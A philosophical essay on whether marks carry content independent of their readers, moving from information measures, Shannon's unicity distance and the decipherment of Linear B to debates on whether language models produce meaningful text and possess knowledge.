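The natural reply is that we should count what is in the decoder before attributing any content to the string. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this reply about computation in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), using the claim that a waterfall can play chess. To use the waterfall, someone has to translate a chess position into a starting state for the water and translate the water's final state back into a move. Aaronson thinks any such program would almost certainly compute the move itself and make no real use of the waterfall. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) turns this into a test. The match between waterfall and chess means little unless someone can establish it with computing methods too weak to solve the chess problem.

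*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* notes that one can also pair each step of any computation with a whole number, so that the list 1, 2, 3 "runs" the program. But the person who makes the pairing has to write out every step. Some translations require less of the reader. A shopkeeper who can't add in his head can still set up two numbers on an abacus and read off their sum, so the abacus must do part of the calculation.

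For texts, the equivalent test is to take the string away and ask whether an equally short decoder could still produce the message. In the case of QXJBM one could, because a program that stores the five letters of WATER is no longer than one that stores five numbers. Chloe Thompson, commenting on Flint's first post, proposed a measure that makes this comparison exact. Let K(*x*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x*, and let K(*x*|*r*) be the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when it receives *r* as input. Then the amount that *r* contains about *x* is

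K(*x*) − K(*x*|*r*).

Suppose a chest lies in one square of a field divided into 1,024 × 1,024 squares. A program that prints the chest's position has to store 20 bits, assuming the position has no pattern that would allow a shorter description. If the program receives a map with a cross on the right square, it only needs instructions for reading off the cross, which are the same for every map. Leaving those instructions aside, the map contains all 20 bits. If the program receives the letters QXJBM instead, it still has to store all 20 bits, so the letters contain no information about the chest's position.

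Changing the programming language changes the measure by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. This partly answers Searle, because although people do have to choose a language, their choice makes hardly any difference for long texts.

How much a short text contains can depend entirely on what the reader supplies. Suppose a program that can read Hungarian takes ten million bits, and a single Hungarian sentence gives the depth of a well. The shortest program that prints the depth will ignore the sentence and store the number, so by this measure the sentence contains nothing. For a library of a million Hungarian books, the ten million bits would be small compared with what the books contain. To get a sensible answer for one sentence, we have to treat Hungarian as given, which means specifying a reader.

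Thompson's measure also counts chance matches. If someone puts a cross on the map at random and happens to hit the right square, the map scores the full 20 bits. At first she thought this was an advantage, because one could examine an inscribed rock from space without knowing how the inscription got there. But nobody could come to *know* where the chest is from a lucky cross. Averaging over all the places the cross might have landed would remove the effect of luck. Thompson then found that this average is close to ordinary mutual information, which Flint had already rejected as a definition of knowledge.

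Another limit she pointed out is that the measure counts the program's length but not its running time. A very short program can recover two 300-digit primes from their product by trying every possible divisor, so by this measure the product contains both primes in full, even though the program would not finish before the sun burned out.

### An inscribed artefact and an ordinary rock

In the same discussion, the commenter Chris_Leong argued that a collection of particles represents something only within an interpretative frame, though one could look for the simplest frame that works. Flint accepted that knowledge depends on a goal, but asked whether there was no objective difference between an ordinary chunk of rock from space and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe and designed so that any intelligent species could decode it.

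There seems to be a difference between a random string and one that describes the fundamental laws of physics, since only the second would give its readers power over their surroundings. Flint doubted that the length of the shortest program that produces a string measures this difference. A random string needs a long program, and he thought the physics string would too.

Comparing each string with other facts helps somewhat. Suppose the aliens' statement of the laws takes 5,000 bits. A program that receives it can predict eclipses, tides and the paths of comets without storing the laws itself. The inscription therefore shortens a very wide range of descriptions, while a random string of the same length shortens none of them. This difference doesn't depend on who finds the artefact.

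However, the inscription can't shorten any of these descriptions by more than 5,000 bits, which seems far too low a value for the laws of physics. The value is so low because K(*x*) is the length of the shortest possible program for *x*, whether or not anyone has found it. The inscription would save its readers centuries of looking for the laws, but Thompson's measure doesn't count time.

The aliens would also have to get their readers to the right decoder without being there to help. A text alone can be enough for this, as it is with some ciphertexts.

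### The length at which a ciphertext fixes its key

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, the mathematician Claude Shannon asked how much ciphertext a codebreaker needs before only one solution makes sense. In a simple substitution cipher, the sender replaces every occurrence of a letter with the same other letter. There are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so specifying one takes log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits.

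The codebreaker's advantage is that English is predictable. If letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits. In real English, where "u" nearly always follows "q" and most strings of letters are nonsense, a letter carries only about 1.5 bits. The other 3.2 bits are *redundancy*. Each further letter of ciphertext therefore rules out about eight in nine of the wrong keys that are left, since 2^3.2 is about 9. The wrong keys run out at roughly

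log₂(26!) / 3.2 = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

This length is the *unicity distance*. Shannon used a lower figure for redundancy, about 2.3 bits, which would give 38 letters. But a short message doesn't contain every letter of the alphabet, so only part of the key matters, which lowered his estimate to about 27. He reported that in practice a codebreaker can usually find several solutions with 20 letters and nearly always only one with 30.

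He also worked through a simpler cipher, which shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. The message was English text starting mid-word, "creases to". With one letter of ciphertext, all 26 shifts are possible. With three letters, four readings are still fairly likely. With four letters, only CREA and PERN (as in "supernatural") are left, and PERN, the wrong one, is more likely, with a probability of 0.63. The fifth letter rules out PERN, because PERNF practically never occurs in English.

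Shannon used this theory to determine when a codebreaker has "read a solution into" a text. His examples include the ciphers that people claimed to find in Shakespeare's works as evidence that Francis Bacon wrote them. A solution is trustworthy if its key makes sense of much more text than the unicity distance, but highly suspicious if the text is only about that long or shorter. This test is a practical way to count what the decoder contributes, because it compares how freely the reader could choose a key with the number of ways the result could have failed to make sense.

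No amount of ciphertext determines the key of a *one-time pad*. The sender shifts each letter by its own random number of places and never reuses the list of numbers. Each letter of ciphertext adds 4.7 bits of key but only 3.2 bits of redundancy, so the codebreaker's uncertainty grows by 1.5 bits per letter. After 1,000 letters it is 1,500 bits, all the information in the message. QXJBM could be WATER or STONE, and the ciphertext gives no reason to prefer either. Shannon called this *perfect secrecy*, because intercepting the ciphertext should not change the probability someone gives to any possible message.

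The receiver, who has the pad, can read the message. But the pad alone is as random as the ciphertext, and the two could swap roles. As with Ana's and Ben's notebooks, only the two together hold the content. The decoder that turned QXJBM into WATER was a one-time pad someone made up after seeing the string. A real pad exists before the message, so the sender has to choose the ciphertext to fit it.

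### Linear B and Linear A

Shannon assumed that the codebreaker knows the language and the type of cipher, but people who decipher ancient scripts often know neither. In 1900 the archaeologist Arthur Evans began finding clay tablets at Knossos in Crete, written in a script now called Linear B, which scribes used from about 1450 BC. Nobody could read the tablets for the next half century.

Linear B has more than 80 signs for sounds, too many for an alphabet and too few for a sign per word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable. The classicist Alice Kober noticed sets of words with the same beginning and different endings, as in languages with case endings. For example, if a scribe spelled the Latin words for "lord" and "to the lord" as do-mi-nu and do-mi-no, the last signs would differ but share a consonant. The last signs of do-mi-no and a-mi-co ("to the friend") would share a vowel.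 Kober could therefore work out which signs shared a consonant or a vowel without knowing how to pronounce any of them.

Michael Ventris, an architect, extended this into a grid with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel. The grid left him far less freedom, because with 15 rows and 5 columns, a reader has to guess only 20 sounds to fix the values of 75 signs. Ventris guessed that some words found only on the Cretan tablets were names of local towns. One of them fitted a-mi-ni-so, for Amnisos, the port of Knossos. The grid carried these values over to other signs, another word came out as ko-no-so, or Knossos, and more and more words turned out to be Greek. This surprised Ventris, who had expected a language related to Etruscan, so he can hardly have read Greek into the tablets because he hoped to find it.

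To read Linear B as Greek, Michael Ventris had to assume that the place names had survived into later Greek, and that a few signs had the sounds of similar signs in a later script from Cyprus. He also needed loose spelling rules, by which scribes left out many consonants and used the same signs for *l* and *r*. For example, ko-wo stands for *korwos*, "boy". Looser rules allow more strings to pass as Greek, and some critics thought his allowed too many.

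The best answer to the critics came from a tablet that Ventris had not used. It lists vessels, with a small drawing of each kind. With his sound values, the word beside the three-legged cauldrons is ti-ri-po-de, "tripods". The word beside a jar with four handles begins with qe-to-ro, an early form of "four", and the one beside a jar without handles is a-no-we, "without ears". Ventris had already settled the values by then, so he could not have adjusted them to make the words fit the drawings.

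A rough calculation in Shannon's style shows why this was possible. A key that matches 75 signs to 75 sounds takes log₂(75!), or about 363 bits, to specify. If each sign of Greek text has even one bit of redundancy, a few hundred signs should be enough to fix the key, and the tablets have many thousands. If the language is also unknown, choosing among 1,000 known languages adds only about ten bits.

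Linear A, an older Cretan script, is still undeciphered, although about 7,400 signs survive. That would be plenty by this calculation, though many of the inscriptions are very short. The greater difficulty is that the calculation assumes the right language is on the reader's list. Many of the signs look like those of Linear B, so scholars can borrow that script's sounds and read the words aloud, but the words don't clearly belong to any known language. Without a language to compare the words with, a reader can't tell a sensible decipherment from a meaningless one.

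Scholars do understand one word, ku-ro. It stands at the end of lists, before a number that equals the sum of the numbers above it, so it must mean something like "total". They can infer this because addition works the same way for everyone. Shannon remarked that if Martian invaders sent each other a message, a codebreaker's estimates of its likely contents would be too uncertain to mean anything. The makers of Flint's artefact could get round this by starting with sums, and then perhaps listing the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off, which any species with the right instruments can measure.

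On the objective-content view, the Linear A tablets contain whatever their scribes wrote. This seems right, because the scribes' language gave their words a meaning. But the tablets may not determine that meaning for a reader who has nothing else. Perhaps nobody will ever recover it, even with unlimited computing power, unless someone finds a related language or a translation.

### Readers with limited time

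The unicity distance also doesn't measure how long it takes to find the key. A machine trying a million keys a second would take trillions of years to go through every key of a simple substitution cipher, yet people solve such puzzles over breakfast, because they can test a guess about one letter before going on to the next. With other ciphers, a long enough message also determines the key, but nobody can break them.

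Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that includes the reader's limits. Let X be a text and Y something a reader wants to know. Let V be the set of methods she is able to use. Each method *f* takes the text, or no text at all (written ∅), and gives a probability to every possible answer. If she gives the right answer a probability of *p*, her uncertainty is −log₂ *p* bits, which is zero if she was certain of it and one bit if she gave it a half. H_V(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains when she has the text and uses the best method in V, and H_V(Y|∅) is the same without the text. The *usable information* is the difference:

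I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

For example, a lock-keeper on a canal chalks two digits on a board every morning, and all pairs from 00 to 99 are equally likely. The lock is open that day if the digits add up to an even number. Anyone who hasn't seen the board has one bit of uncertainty about the lock. Three people know the rule and read the board:

- A woman who can add removes the whole bit.
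- A small boy can recognise digits but can't add, and bases his guess on just one of them. Whichever digit he looks at, the sum is as likely to be odd as even, so he has no usable information.
- His sister can add only when the total is below ten. That is true of 55 of the 100 pairs. Of the other 45 pairs, 25 have an even sum, so when she gets stuck she has H(25/45) = 0.99 bits of uncertainty. Her average is 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45 bits, which leaves her with 0.55 bits of usable information.

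Suppose the woman writes the last digit of the sum under the lock-keeper's numbers. If he wrote 47, she writes 1. The boy can learn to tell from this digit whether the lock is open, so his usable information rises from zero to one bit, even though the lock-keeper's numbers already determined the digit. Usable information can therefore increase through calculation, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could get as much from the ciphertext as from the original, but the ciphertext is practically useless to a human reader until someone decrypts it. Similarly, Flint's computer can add usable information when it turns video recordings into a floor plan.

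*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) stresses that usable information, unlike mutual information, has a direction. Two large primes contain plenty of usable information about their product, because multiplying is easy, but the product contains hardly any about the primes. If V includes every possible method, the measure reduces to mutual information. The measure also handles the program that prints the same sentence about the well for every input. V must always include the option of ignoring the text, so a reader gets no credit for a prediction she could have made without it.

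The measure is an average over many texts, so a single text can score lower. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for individual cases, which is negative when a reader would have predicted better by ignoring the text. The result also depends heavily on which methods are in V. If the boy could memorise the answers for all 100 pairs, he would get the full bit without learning to add. This dependence is acceptable because anyone who uses the definition has to state which methods the reader can use.

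### The depth of the well in cipher

Suppose the farmer had written his entry in a substitution cipher, with one set of replacements for letters and another for digits. "The well in the lower field is 31 metres deep" has 34 letters, slightly more than the unicity distance, so his granddaughter could probably use the redundancy of English to recover all the words. But she could not recover the depth, because the rest of the sentence doesn't make it predictable. Any two-digit number with two different digits would make equally good sense, which leaves 81 possible depths.

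If the rest of the book contained columns of figures with their totals, she could work out the digits too, because only one assignment of digits might make all the sums correct. So she can sometimes work out the depth from the two marks when she has the whole book, even if she couldn't from a torn-out page. How far the marks' content is a property of the text depends on how much text there is and how much of it she can check against what she knows independently, such as English and arithmetic.

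Searle is right that marks are symbols only for someone who treats them as symbols. It doesn't follow that readers can make a text mean whatever they like, and with a long text they have very little choice. Even with the plain entry in the farm book, the granddaughter supplies far more information than she gets. She needs a whole language to read it, while a depth between 1 and 99 metres is less than seven bits. But she uses the same English to read every other page, and she couldn't have worked out from English alone that the well is 31 metres deep.

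## Text generated by Markov chains and language models

The farmer meant something by each entry, even if he wrote in cipher, but it isn't clear that anybody means anything by the sentences a language model generates. A *language model* is a program that gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. It can write by picking one according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Its builders set the probabilities using text that people have already written, called its *training text*. Markov's table for *Eugene Onegin* was a tiny language model that could generate only V's and C's. A large model can generate a page about wells that nobody has written before.

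On the conduit view, marks mean something only because of the people who write and read them. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask whether new text from a model fits this view. They defend the view by explaining how new text could have derived meaning, then describe a case that the explanation doesn't cover.

### A page that flies into a photocopier

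When a biographer writes that Shakespeare was born in 1564, her word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet, and so does the same word in every printed copy of her book. If a loose page flies into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident, the word on the copy still refers to him. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that derived meaning requires only the right chain of causes back to somebody's original words. They borrow the idea from a well-known theory of names, on which people can refer to Shakespeare today because they learned his name from others, in a chain that goes back to his own time.

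The simplest language model picks single words from its training text and ignores their order. Suppose the training text is "The well is deep. The well is dry. The pond is dry." One could write each of its twelve words on a slip of paper, draw a slip, copy the word, put the slip back and draw again. Lederman and Mahowald say that each copied word has derived meaning, as a photocopied word does, because it comes from a word that somebody wrote. But the results are mostly gibberish such as "is dry the the". Four draws produce "the well is dry" with a probability of only 1 in 576 (3/12 × 2/12 × 3/12 × 2/12). Lederman and Mahowald deny that this fluke is really a sentence and compare it to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of one.

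A two-word model (an n-gram model with *n* = 2) picks each word based on the one before. In the training text, "pond" follows "the" one time in three, and "deep" follows "is" one time in three. So a sentence that starts with "the" has a 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 probability of being "the pond is deep". A three-word model picks each word based on the previous two. It never produces that sentence, because only "dry" follows "pond is" in the training text.

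| Sentence | Share of training text | Two-word model | Three-word model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The well is deep | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| The well is dry | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| The pond is deep | 0 | 1/9 | 0 |
| The pond is dry | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/3 |

The two-word model picks the last word using only the word "is", so its choice doesn't depend on whether the sentence is about the well or the pond. Lederman and Mahowald make the same point about a two-word model that prints "Shakespeare wrote plays", where only "wrote" connects the first word to the last. They think short phrases from two-word and three-word models may have derived meaning but longer sentences probably don't, though they call this a borderline case.

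An n-gram model with a very large *n* copies its training text. If it predicts each word from the previous 999, those 999 words will nearly always occur only once in the training text, with a single word after them, so the model reproduces the text word for word. Its sentences then have derived meaning for the same reason a photocopy's do. Models with a small *n* produce new sentences, but these may not mean anything. Large language models produce sentences that are new and also seem to mean something.

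### What holds a new sentence together

To explain this, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name chosen at random. From the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564." This is false, and perhaps nobody had ever thought it before, but it clearly means something. The name comes from one text and the rest of the sentence from another. Because the program reliably preserves the structure of the sentence it receives, the new sentence inherits that structure as well as the meanings of the words.

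Good grammar alone isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the important feature is *intelligibility*. If a model prints intelligible sentences because its training text was intelligible, its new sentences have derived meaning. Their rough test of this "because" is whether the model would reliably print intelligible text if trained on intelligible text, and unintelligible text if trained on unintelligible text. Large language models seem to pass. Nearly everything they print is intelligible, and a model trained on gibberish would surely print gibberish.

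Even the two-word model passes this test when it is trained on the three sentences about the well and the pond, because all four sentences it can print are intelligible. It would fail if it were trained on a novel. This suggests that whether a model's sentences have derived meaning depends on its training text as well as its design. Lederman and Mahowald could accept this, because they judge a process by the features it preserves, not the features it works with. A photocopier responds only to light and dark patches, but it still copies words. Likewise, a language model's sentences aren't necessarily meaningless just because it works one piece of a word at a time.

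Their account doesn't define intelligibility. A page of tide predictions is intelligible to a sailor but not to everyone, so the account may need to specify a kind of reader.

It also explains only meaning, and a false sentence such as "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is as intelligible as a true one. Even if "the pond is deep" has derived meaning when the two-word model prints it, a reader can't learn from it that the pond is deep, because the word "deep" came from a sentence about the well. A large model's statement that Shakespeare was born in 1564 is more useful if the model prints that year because many people have written it, and they wrote it because of the historical records. So readers can sometimes gain knowledge from such a model, as they can from an accurate book, depending on how reliably its statements follow the facts.

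### Marion Starlight

The second half of the paper is about names that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them without saying who they were. The model described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

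In a second task, a model makes a new picture out of typed characters, invents names for its parts and uses those names to describe it. Here even the things named are new. Lederman and Mahowald didn't systematically test how well models do this. They assume that models can do it and ask what would follow.

Human intentions could enter at four other points. One is the feedback people give when they rate a model's answers during training. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this feedback is essential, because the raters hold the model's words to a standard of truth. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models produce apparently meaningful text before anyone rates their answers. They expect, but haven't shown, that models can also invent names without this feedback.

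The model's creators might also supply the meaning. A very precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, and the reading means that temperature because the makers intended every reading to stand for a temperature. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same model for different purposes, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. They think it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything. But this is less odd if meaning can depend on use, as with Dennett and Haugeland's vending machine.

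A third possibility is that the user who typed the request intended the new name, whatever it was, to refer to the person the model described. To rule this out, Lederman and Mahowald imagine that somebody feeds random strings to a model and one happens to be the request for a renamed historical figure. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, although no user intended anything. The example is awkward for them because, by their own account, a request produced by chance isn't really a sentence. Someone who accepts that may also doubt that the reply means anything.

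They think the most promising possibility is the fourth, that readers supply the meaning. Cappelen and Dever's receiver-centred account takes this approach. The objection is that readers would understand a sentence in the sand equally well whether a person or the wind had written it, yet only the person's seems to mean anything. A defender could reply, as with the sentence about the well that a machine printed by chance, that both sentences have meaning but only the person's can carry information. This position isn't absurd, and it would also apply to Marion Starlight.

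A more ordinary case suggests that a new name can refer to someone even if no mind is involved at the moment it is produced. When a hospital's computer gives a new patient the code K-7731, the code refers to her straight away, though no person chose it, because the hospital's staff had set up a practice in which each new code stands for the patient who receives it. Nobody wrote a similar rule for a language model to name historical figures, but people invent names and aliases all the time, and the training text must be full of examples. The model could have learned this practice as it learned grammar, and its description of Robespierre, written in existing words, would then determine whom the new name stands for.

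Lederman and Mahowald might answer that derived meaning becomes complicated when stretched this far, and that it is simpler to suppose the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. This supposition also predicts the model's other answers. If someone asks where Marion Starlight was born, one would expect the reply to fit Arras, Robespierre's birthplace. An interpretationist would take the success of this explanation as evidence that models have intentions.

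The strength of this evidence is limited by one's confidence in interpretationism. Suppose someone gives the theory a probability of 40% and thinks that models have no intentions if it is false. If the example raises her estimate of the chance that models have intentions, assuming the theory is true, from 50% to 80%, her overall estimate rises from 20% to 32%. Further examples of clever behaviour could not take it above 40% unless they also gave her a reason to accept the theory. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the example should raise the estimate, and they think it will take a wide range of behaviour to settle whether models have intentions.

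### "Only a Markov chain"

A language model is formally a Markov chain, and people sometimes dismiss this kind of evidence by saying that it is only that. A model picks the next word based on many earlier words, but only those that fit in its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can process at once. If one treats everything in the window as a single state, the next state depends only on the present one. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues prove this for any model of this kind in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024). They also extract the complete table from a toy model that reads up to three digits, each 0 or 1, and so has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states.

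Large models read *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. With 50,000 different tokens and a window of 1,000, the number of possible full windows is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699.

For GPT-3, a model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues calculate that the table would have about 10^9,632 nonzero entries, far more than the 10^750 branches of Block's conversation tree. The training text had only about 5 × 10^11 tokens. Nobody could store such a table, and nearly all of its rows are for windows that never occurred in the training text, so the model has to calculate each row as it uses it.

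Suppose a simpler Markov chain prints 1 if the last three digits add up to an odd number, and 0 otherwise. A table for this rule has eight rows. If the rule applies to the last 1,000 digits instead, the table needs 2^1,000 rows, or about 10^301, but a program that adds up the digits is hardly any longer than the one for three digits. A machine with the table and a machine with the program would be the same Markov chain. So when we call something a Markov chain, we describe how its next state depends on its present state, but not how it works out that next state. We need to know that too if we accept the use view, or if we think Block's machine has no beliefs because of how it works inside.

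A person may also count as a Markov chain, if the next physical state of her body and surroundings depends only on the present state and on chance. She would still know where she lives, so the fact that a language model is a Markov chain does not show that it knows nothing.

The description does imply some limits. Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, points out that a chain with a finite memory cannot learn every pattern exactly. For example, if an opening bracket has dropped out of a model's window, the model can't tell that it still has to close the bracket. People have similar trouble with long sums if they can't write anything down. Shalizi also says that models often learn shortcuts that work badly on unfamiliar cases. This criticism is more serious, but it is about what particular models have learned, and one has to test them to find out whether it is true.

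Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, also think it is too crude to describe a model as taking a random walk from word to word, since its probabilities depend on the whole context. They argue that whether people should treat its output as knowledge depends on the whole practice in which people request, check and use the text. Even a perfect description of the mechanism wouldn't settle the question, they add, just as no description of a moving pen would settle whether the legal argument it writes is sound. They also complain that people and models are often compared unfairly, because the person is considered together with her instruments, archives and critical colleagues, but the model is considered by itself.

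This helps show whether a hospital can know things with the help of a model, but it doesn't show whether the model knows anything. Cabitza and Colombo say that understanding belongs to the wider practice, and that no plausible account makes current models knowers comparable to people. That conclusion needs support from a theory of what a knower is.

### Libraries, markets and models

The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds the best-known recent view similar to the conduit view. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue that language models are *cultural technologies*, like writing, print and libraries, which help people learn what others have found out. They distinguish imitation, which passes knowledge or skill from one person to another, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with the world.

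They tested the distinction with puzzles in which the usual tool was missing. For example, someone holding a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve could use a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid goes with coffee, but the pot would work as a sleeve. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. The language models did much worse, though they were nearly as good as people at identifying which objects usually go together. The test was reasonable, but the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

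Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare these models to markets. The price of wheat sums up what many farmers, millers and bakers know about their own harvests and needs, and it can guide what each of them does even though none of them knows all of this. Similarly, they say, a model sums up an enormous amount of human writing, and someone who asks it for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants.

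The comparison makes their view more flexible than the simplest conduit view, because a market can arrive at a price that no buyer or seller had in mind. A new result from a model therefore doesn't refute their view. But, as with the schoolgirl who learned where the Danube goes, the source of a model's material can't show that the model knows nothing. Farrell and colleagues also argue that intelligent agents perceive a changing world, act on it and revise their ideas about it, while large models have no conception of truth and falsity and simply generate text and images. This argument is stronger, and it depends on what a given system can do.

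Shalizi, who co-wrote the 2025 article, says that models work by picking up formulas, such as the usual plot of a story or shape of a scientific paper. He says that one generated passage in his talk is all wrong about him but completely right about many people like him. The passage shows that what a generated text means can differ from the information it gives. Its sentences are about Shalizi because they use his name, but a reader could learn from them only what such people are usually like.

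### Whether Bob and the program both know about Burundi

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. She then gets the same answer from a program built on a language model. She might say that Bob and the program both knew the answer. But Bob understands that Alice is asking and wants to inform her, and he could check his answer by looking at a map or asking someone. The language model inside the program only predicts which words are likely to come next.

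Shanahan argues that knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing a fact about Africa. Someone can know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that she knows that twinkle twinkle little. He is right, but a system could have both kinds of knowledge. It could predict "Burundi" by remembering that the word often follows that question, or by working out the answer from stored information about where countries are. The nursery rhyme example doesn't show which of these a model does.

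Shanahan accepts that a model *contains* knowledge in the sense that an encyclopaedia does, and that it may contain everyday knowledge that no encyclopaedia records. But he denies that a model by itself possesses any knowledge. Similarly, someone who said that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was would be using a figure of speech.

Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a system built on a language model can never have beliefs, because it only predicts words. He rejects this interpretation in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024). He is concerned with when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and he thinks this is a matter of degree. The word is misleading for a bare model, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. It is less misleading for a chatbot, and less still for systems that take in pictures, run programs or control a robot. He says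 the word fits best where a creature finds something out and changes what it does, as when one person asks another whether a pot is full of water, and the other goes over, looks in and reports back.

This seems better than asking whether "language models" in general have beliefs, and it fits the use view well. But his account leaves open how much contact with the world is enough. Someone who has lost her sight and can't leave her bed can still have beliefs about a pot that others describe to her, though she acquired this ability in a very different way.

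Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul had a similar dispute with Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson. Yildirim and Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which a model gains by using next-word prediction as an instrument, and they ask how much of people's ordinary knowledge of the world this might include. Goddu, Noë and Thompson reply that language models don't know anything. They object to treating a model as an agent, and to the idea that the capacity for mere prediction could lead to an understanding of causes. Both objections are strongest against a model that only receives text, and are harder to apply to a system that can run an experiment, detect that it failed and try something else.

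### A survey and some tests of consistency

Fierro and colleagues, whose five definitions of knowledge were discussed earlier, also surveyed researchers. They recruited volunteers through mailing lists and contacts at other universities, and 105 people replied, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated statements of the five definitions from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement), then answered questions about whether language models know anything. Some of those who replied to the last two questions were undecided or found them unclear.

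| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they, in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The two groups also preferred somewhat different definitions. Of the computer scientists, 52% agreed that knowledge is true belief, while 49% of the philosophers disagreed. The philosophers' most popular definition, at 62%, was that knowledge comes from intellectual virtue (roughly, that someone reaches the truth because she was aiming at it in a good way). Among the computer scientists, 57% agreed with this definition, and the same share agreed that knowledge is justified true belief. Most people in both groups rejected the definition that treats knowledge as basic.

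The survey is interesting as a record of opinion in 2024, but it was small and the respondents chose to take part. It included only about 38 computer scientists, so the gap between 34% and 31% is roughly one person. The philosophers' doubts are clearer. These doubts don't seem to come from thinking that only people can know things, because only 22% of the philosophers denied that non-human entities can have knowledge.

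Fierro and colleagues also illustrated how to test a model under different definitions of knowledge. They asked a small model, Llama-3-8B, about platypuses. It replied that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs and that mammals don't lay eggs. These answers contradict each other, so the model failed the strictest definition, which requires a system's beliefs to be consistent and to include everything that follows from them. It passed a looser one, which requires a belief to lead to mostly correct predictions. The looser verdict seems fairer, because plenty of people would say that mammals don't lay eggs, and nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. When Fierro and colleagues asked the model to explain its answer step by step, it mentioned that some mammals do lay eggs.

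Researchers can also test a model by changing one stored fact and checking whether related answers change. For example, they alter a model so that it names a different football club for Lionel Messi, then ask which league he plays in and which country he lives in. If those answers change to match, the model has used the new fact to work them out, as the use view requires. If they don't, the fact is more like an entry changed on one page of a book while the other pages stay the same.

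In tests from 2023 and 2024, editing a fact in a language model often changed the model's answer about that fact but not its answers to questions that depend on it. This is some evidence against the models having knowledge, but it is also evidence that the editing methods are flawed. A person who had a single memory changed by surgery might also give inconsistent answers afterwards, and that wouldn't show that they had known nothing before.

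### Proofs that no writer had

If a machine typed a valid proof by chance, the proof would refute the conduit view's fourth premise, that the writer's knowledge and the reader's skill explain whatever the reader learns. Nobody will ever see a proof of substantial length produced this way, but recent mathematics provides real counterexamples. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test with 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each AI system had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With one attempt at each problem and a budget of $300 per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other systems solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more.

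*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the training data of the tested models ends before anyone solved any of these problems. So unless somebody kept a proof secret, no writer of the training text knew the results. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a solution to an open problem may only combine existing ideas in a new way. This is a good reason not to exaggerate how original the proofs are, but the premise still fails, because a mathematician who reads such a proof learns something that no earlier writer knew. Luck isn't a plausible explanation either, since Astra disproved one of the conjectures in all six of its attempts.

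None of this shows that Astra knows the theorems it proved. A very simple program could print every possible string in order of length, run each through the proof checker and stop at the first valid proof of the theorem. Given unlimited time, it would find a proof of anything provable in Lean, but few people would say that it knew the result. Astra can't be working like that, because the search would take far too long. During the test, Astra could run programs and use Lean to check its work, so it could detect a failed step and try another. That is closer to Shanahan's example of looking into the pot than to anything a book does, and a defender of the use view could say that the system had some knowledge while it was working. Someone who thinks that knowledge requires belief would still need a reason, beyond the correct proof, to say that the system believed the theorem.
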